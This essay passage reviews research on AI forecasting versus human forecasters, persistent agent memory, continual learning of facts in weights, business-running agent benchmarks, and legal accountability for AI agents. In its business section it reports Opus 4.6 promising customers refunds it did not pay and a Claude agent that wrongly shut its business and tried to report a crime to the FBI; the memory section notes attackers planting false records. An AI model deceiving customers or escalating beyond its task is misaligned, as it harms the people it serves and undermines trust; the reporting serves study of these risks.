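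Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and it plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

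Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, an AI forecaster did no better than the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market trackers. Copying would weaken the evidence about stakes, because some of those prices come from traders who lose money when they are wrong, and a system that repeats them benefits from the traders' stakes. But copying can't easily explain the results on dataset questions, which don't come from a prediction market and which the systems caught up on first.

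Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a tournament with a current human comparison. In spring 2026 ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 of the questions put to 173 AI entrants, or bots, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. It then compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

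where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If it rains after the bots said 70 percent and the Pros said 80, the bots score about −13.

The bots' average was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts it at −0.26 for the following season, a gap between bots and Pros far too small to distinguish from luck. Good Judgment's remark that the Pros had led every season "by a large margin" therefore no longer holds. Still, four of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Combining forecasts helps only when the bots are good, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

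On 5 September 2026, an AI beat human forecasters to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open competition, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The Cup gives the most points to forecasters who stay closest to the truth for longest. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The article cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that questions lasting four months don't test forecasts over several years.

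### What the forecasters have instead of a stake

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changes his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He still thinks models lack the feel for how things go that people get from living, but he now considers this lack less important. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. Preseen's system could read election results in Amharic for one question and follow Vatican newsletters for another, so it could base more of its forecast on explicit evidence.

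These systems also have plenty of outcome feedback. Their training text describes how many past events turned out, and some companies train their own forecasting models. Companies can also test a system repeatedly on the same past event, as the Hindustan Times article explains. A developer gives the system only the information available on some past date, compares its forecast with what happened, changes the instructions and tries again. The second attempt is a fair test only because the system doesn't remember the first. A person who knows who won an election can't forecast it again. Developers have to choose events that happened after the model was trained, because the method fails if the training text already contains the result. They also have to record the results of each trial, so the process still requires memory outside the forecaster.

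In its standard prompt, Metaculus gives its in-house bots a small fictional stake by telling each model that it is "a professional forecaster interviewing for a job". The instructions that follow are probably more useful. They require the model to state the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also advises the model to give extra weight to the status quo. Every in-house bot receives much the same prompt, so the results can't show whether the job-interview framing helps, but the experiments with tips and threats give little reason to expect that it does.

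Most tournament questions are about what will happen regardless of what the forecaster does. The water company needs to know what will happen if it opens the gates and if it doesn't. In the notation of expected utility, the tournaments mainly test *P(o)*, while a decision requires *P(o | a)* for each possible action. A system could estimate *P(o)* very well and still give bad advice about opening the gates. De Neufville makes the related point that a decision-maker needs to know why an event is likely and what would make it less so. The tournament results are therefore strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require a stake, but weaker evidence about predicting the effects of one's own actions.

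### Memory as a product

A forecasting system can start each question afresh, but an assistant that works with the same person for months would waste their time if it did. Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), which describes a developer workshop, warns that an agent loses everything it learned when a session closes. The workshop teaches developers to add persistent memory and then use a process called dreaming, which consolidates batches of past transcripts into structured records. In a talk on its Managed Agents service, Anthropic (2026) says that dreaming also verifies and enriches the memory between sessions.

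Dreaming edits stored information and does not change the model's weights. In a similar procedure, repeatedly rewriting its lessons made GPT-5.4 worse at puzzles, so developers would be wise to keep the original transcripts.

Memory products differ in who controls the records. Anthropic's memory tool, released to developers in September 2025, let the model create, edit and delete files in a memory folder. The folder was stored on the developer's own systems, where the developer could inspect or clear it. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT could draw on both saved memories and past conversations. Users could read saved memories and delete them individually, and they could turn off the use of past conversations. Deleting a conversation did not delete a memory saved from it, so users had to delete both to remove a fact completely.

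*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Besides memories of events, these agents may keep a user's preferences, unfinished tasks, passwords and permissions. A summary written months ago can outweigh new evidence because a search finds it more easily, and an old permission can let the agent do something its user no longer wants. Researchers have worked much more on storing and retrieving this information than on removing it or undoing its effects. If someone deletes a false record, the general lessons the agent wrote from it may remain.

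An agent's stored records are easy to edit or delete, unlike a dam engineer's memory of a flood. This is useful if a record is false or private, but it also lets an attacker plant a false record in one session that misleads the agent weeks later.

### Writing new facts into the weights

Developers could instead keep training a model on data from its use. Cursor, which makes programming software, has done this with its Composer model, updating it as often as every five hours from its work for users. Most companies don't, partly because training on new material can degrade what a model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

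O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how much a model forgets earlier facts as it learns new ones. They trained a small Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets cold. In one condition, the model saw each fact repeatedly in the same two formats. In another, it saw 24 varied examples of each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. After training, the researchers asked the model about the first nineteen facts.

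The model trained on repeated statements answered 1 percent of the questions correctly, and the one trained on varied examples answered 46 percent. Variety also helped the model apply facts, in addition to reciting them. A model trained on repeated statements might reproduce the statement that Zorvathine melts in the cold but not infer that a Zorvathine flask can't hold liquid nitrogen.

How well the model remembered earlier facts depended on how the researchers taught it later ones. In a separate test, they taught it one fact and then ten more. When they taught the ten through repeated statements, accuracy on the first fact fell to 8 or 9 percent, however they had taught that fact. Accuracy stayed between 44 and 48 percent when they used varied examples instead.

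O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts that the model had learned from repeated statements but now failed every question about. Learning such a fact had raised the probability the model assigned to a sentence stating it, and typically 69 percent of that increase remained. Failure to answer questions about a fact is therefore poor evidence that training has erased it.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update a model while keeping the released file recoverable. Many released models store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values. If those values lie 0.1 apart, any number between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3, so training can move a weight from 0.3 to 0.34 and it will still round to 0.3. The method confines all new learning to these ranges, so rounding the weights restores the original model. The update is a separate file that an operator can remove.

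Later updates still interfered with earlier ones. After five more tasks, the model retained 19.3 percent of what it had learned on the first. When the researchers mixed samples of the earlier material into each new round of training, it retained 84.8 percent. A longer procedure, tested on a model with 8 billion parameters, also renewed the stored file at intervals. Performance on every earlier task ended at 92.8 percent or more of its original level, but the model became worse at learning new material. Its recall of what it had just been taught fell from 0.761 on the first task to 0.376 on the last in one run, and from 0.818 to 0.447 in the other.

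The remedy for forgetting was to mix old material back in, so someone had to keep that material outside the model. Writing knowledge into weights did not replace agent memory, at least in these experiments. It also did not give the model memories of its own past, because the researchers chose the facts and the model had no part in discovering them.

### Agents that run a business

To run a shop, an agent must predict demand, remember orders and pursue a profit for months. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave language-model agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agents ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a fee of $2 a day. They could also save notes and search them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for a person who played once.

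Even the best models failed badly in some runs. In one, Claude assumed that a delivery had arrived before it had, couldn't find the goods, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report a crime to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between when agents failed and when their context windows filled up, which is evidence against forgetting as the cause. Many of the failures began when the agent misread its situation and treated the misreading as fact, a problem that better records won't fix.

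In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone questioned the discounts, it announced that it would end them, but it started offering them again within days. Poor memory may explain why it resumed the discounts, but it doesn't explain why Claude passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

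In a second phase, newer Claude models had better records of customers and stock, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money, although people could still talk the models into bad deals. The models, the records and the procedures all changed, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from memory.

Results in simulations have also improved. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with some dishonest suppliers. Gemini 3 Pro averaged a final balance of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. An agent can therefore pursue an assigned objective for a long time even though its continued operation doesn't depend on the profit. But the instructions told the agent to do whatever it took to maximise its bank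 balance, and Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 promised customers refunds that it didn't pay. Omissions from an objective, such as honesty towards customers, become more serious as agents get better at pursuing it.

### What these systems supply

In the table below, "measured" means an experiment or trial supports the entry, and "argued" means the entry rests on reasoning about how companies build and run the systems.

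| Feature | Do deployed systems have it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past events | Yes, in stores outside the model | Measured: searchable records improve answers about the past |
| Continuity between sessions | Partly: a new session can read what an earlier one saved | Measured for performance |
| Outcome feedback | Yes, where someone collects results and uses them | Measured: reward training and tested lessons raise scores |
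| Persistent objectives | Yes, while the instructions stay in place | Measured: agents pursue profit for a simulated year |
| Dependence on results that nobody can switch off | No: an operator can keep the model running after any failure | Argued |
| One continuing bearer across copies and resets | No: operators can copy, restart and recombine the parts | Argued |
| Loss that falls on the system | No: owners, users or bystanders pay | Argued |

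The entry on dependence could change if a company built an agent that had to pay for its own computing and stopped running when it ran out of money. But the company could restart the agent from a saved copy, so the dependence would last only as long as the company chose to enforce it.

### Penalties and accountability

Suppose a regulator would fine the water company £2 million for flooding a road without warning. The model estimates a 5 percent chance of a fine if the company opens gate 2 at noon and a 1 percent chance if it waits until three, so the expected fines are £100,000 and £20,000. The model can get both figures right even though it has no money to lose. The threat of a fine influences the company, which decides whether to include fines in the gate controller's objective. If it does, the controller will wait unless opening at noon is worth at least £80,000 more. Otherwise, the forecast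 of a fine won't affect when the controller opens the gate.

This arrangement depends on knowing which company or person is behind an action. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the models involved no longer exist, and nobody can say which one approved using that connection. It is also unclear whether the original agent and its copies count as one agent or eighteen.

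Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks for the law. "Thin" identification connects each AI action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identification picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals. They think the law will need both, because agents will make many decisions that no human reviews. A penalty could deter an agent if it left the agent less able to achieve its goals, whether or not the agent was conscious. But it has to fall on the agent that misbehaved, since taking resources from a different agent would have no deterrent effect.

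One proposal is a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, so a victim could trace the action to the A-corp and its owners. An A-corp would also own the money and computing power its AIs need, and one whose managers made bad choices would eventually run out of money. Managers would therefore have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, and to avoid damages that would use up those resources.

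This would give an AI agent something close to an endogenous stake, by law instead of biology. It assumes that the managers have lasting goals and will protect the resources they need to pursue them. The vending agents guarded their money, at least when instructed to, but Zhou and Ackerman's models ranked outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones they preferred. If the managers don't respond to the threat of losses, only bankruptcy will remove the bad A-corps, and each may harm people before it fails. An A-corp with few assets could also cause far more damage than it could pay for.

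Hu and Rong, in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, object that a fine on an A-corp may never reach whatever makes its decisions. They use "pain" to mean a signal that corrects later behaviour, without claiming that anything hurts. To receive it, a system needs a boundary between itself and other things, a place where such signals accumulate, a process that turns them into lasting changes, and future behaviour that depends on those changes. They argue that current language-model agents meet none of these conditions, because people can swap, copy or reset every part.

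They write that a system without these features "can model consequences without being shaped by them" and compare it to the patients in the Iowa Gambling Task who knew which decks were bad. But the results with reordered cards make that task weak support for their view.

Deterrence works through expectation, so it does not need all four of the conditions that Hu and Rong also say it requires. A driver who has never had a speeding fine still slows down for a camera. A gate controller with frozen weights and no record of earlier fines can likewise avoid one if it predicts the fine correctly and its objective includes the cost. The conditions matter more for correcting a system after it has done wrong.

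Developers can make such corrections by retraining, which changes the weights that produced the behaviour. Hu and Rong reply that someone may keep using an uncorrected copy, and that later training may overwrite the correction. Experiments by O'Neill and colleagues make the worry about overwriting credible, although they tested facts, not behaviour. Retraining also has an advantage over punishing people, since the company can replace the old weights with the corrected ones in every copy it runs.

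Until agents can receive consequences in their sense, Hu and Rong want a human to answer for every high-stakes use. They warn against choosing someone who can't control the system. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had disabled its emergency braking during tests. Uber faced no criminal liability, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Hu and Rong would require the responsible person to have real control, liability in proportion to that control, and the authority to shut the system down. At the reservoir, an engineer who can refuse the model's release order and close the gates herself would qualify, but having her name on the order wouldn't be enough if she could only watch the screen.
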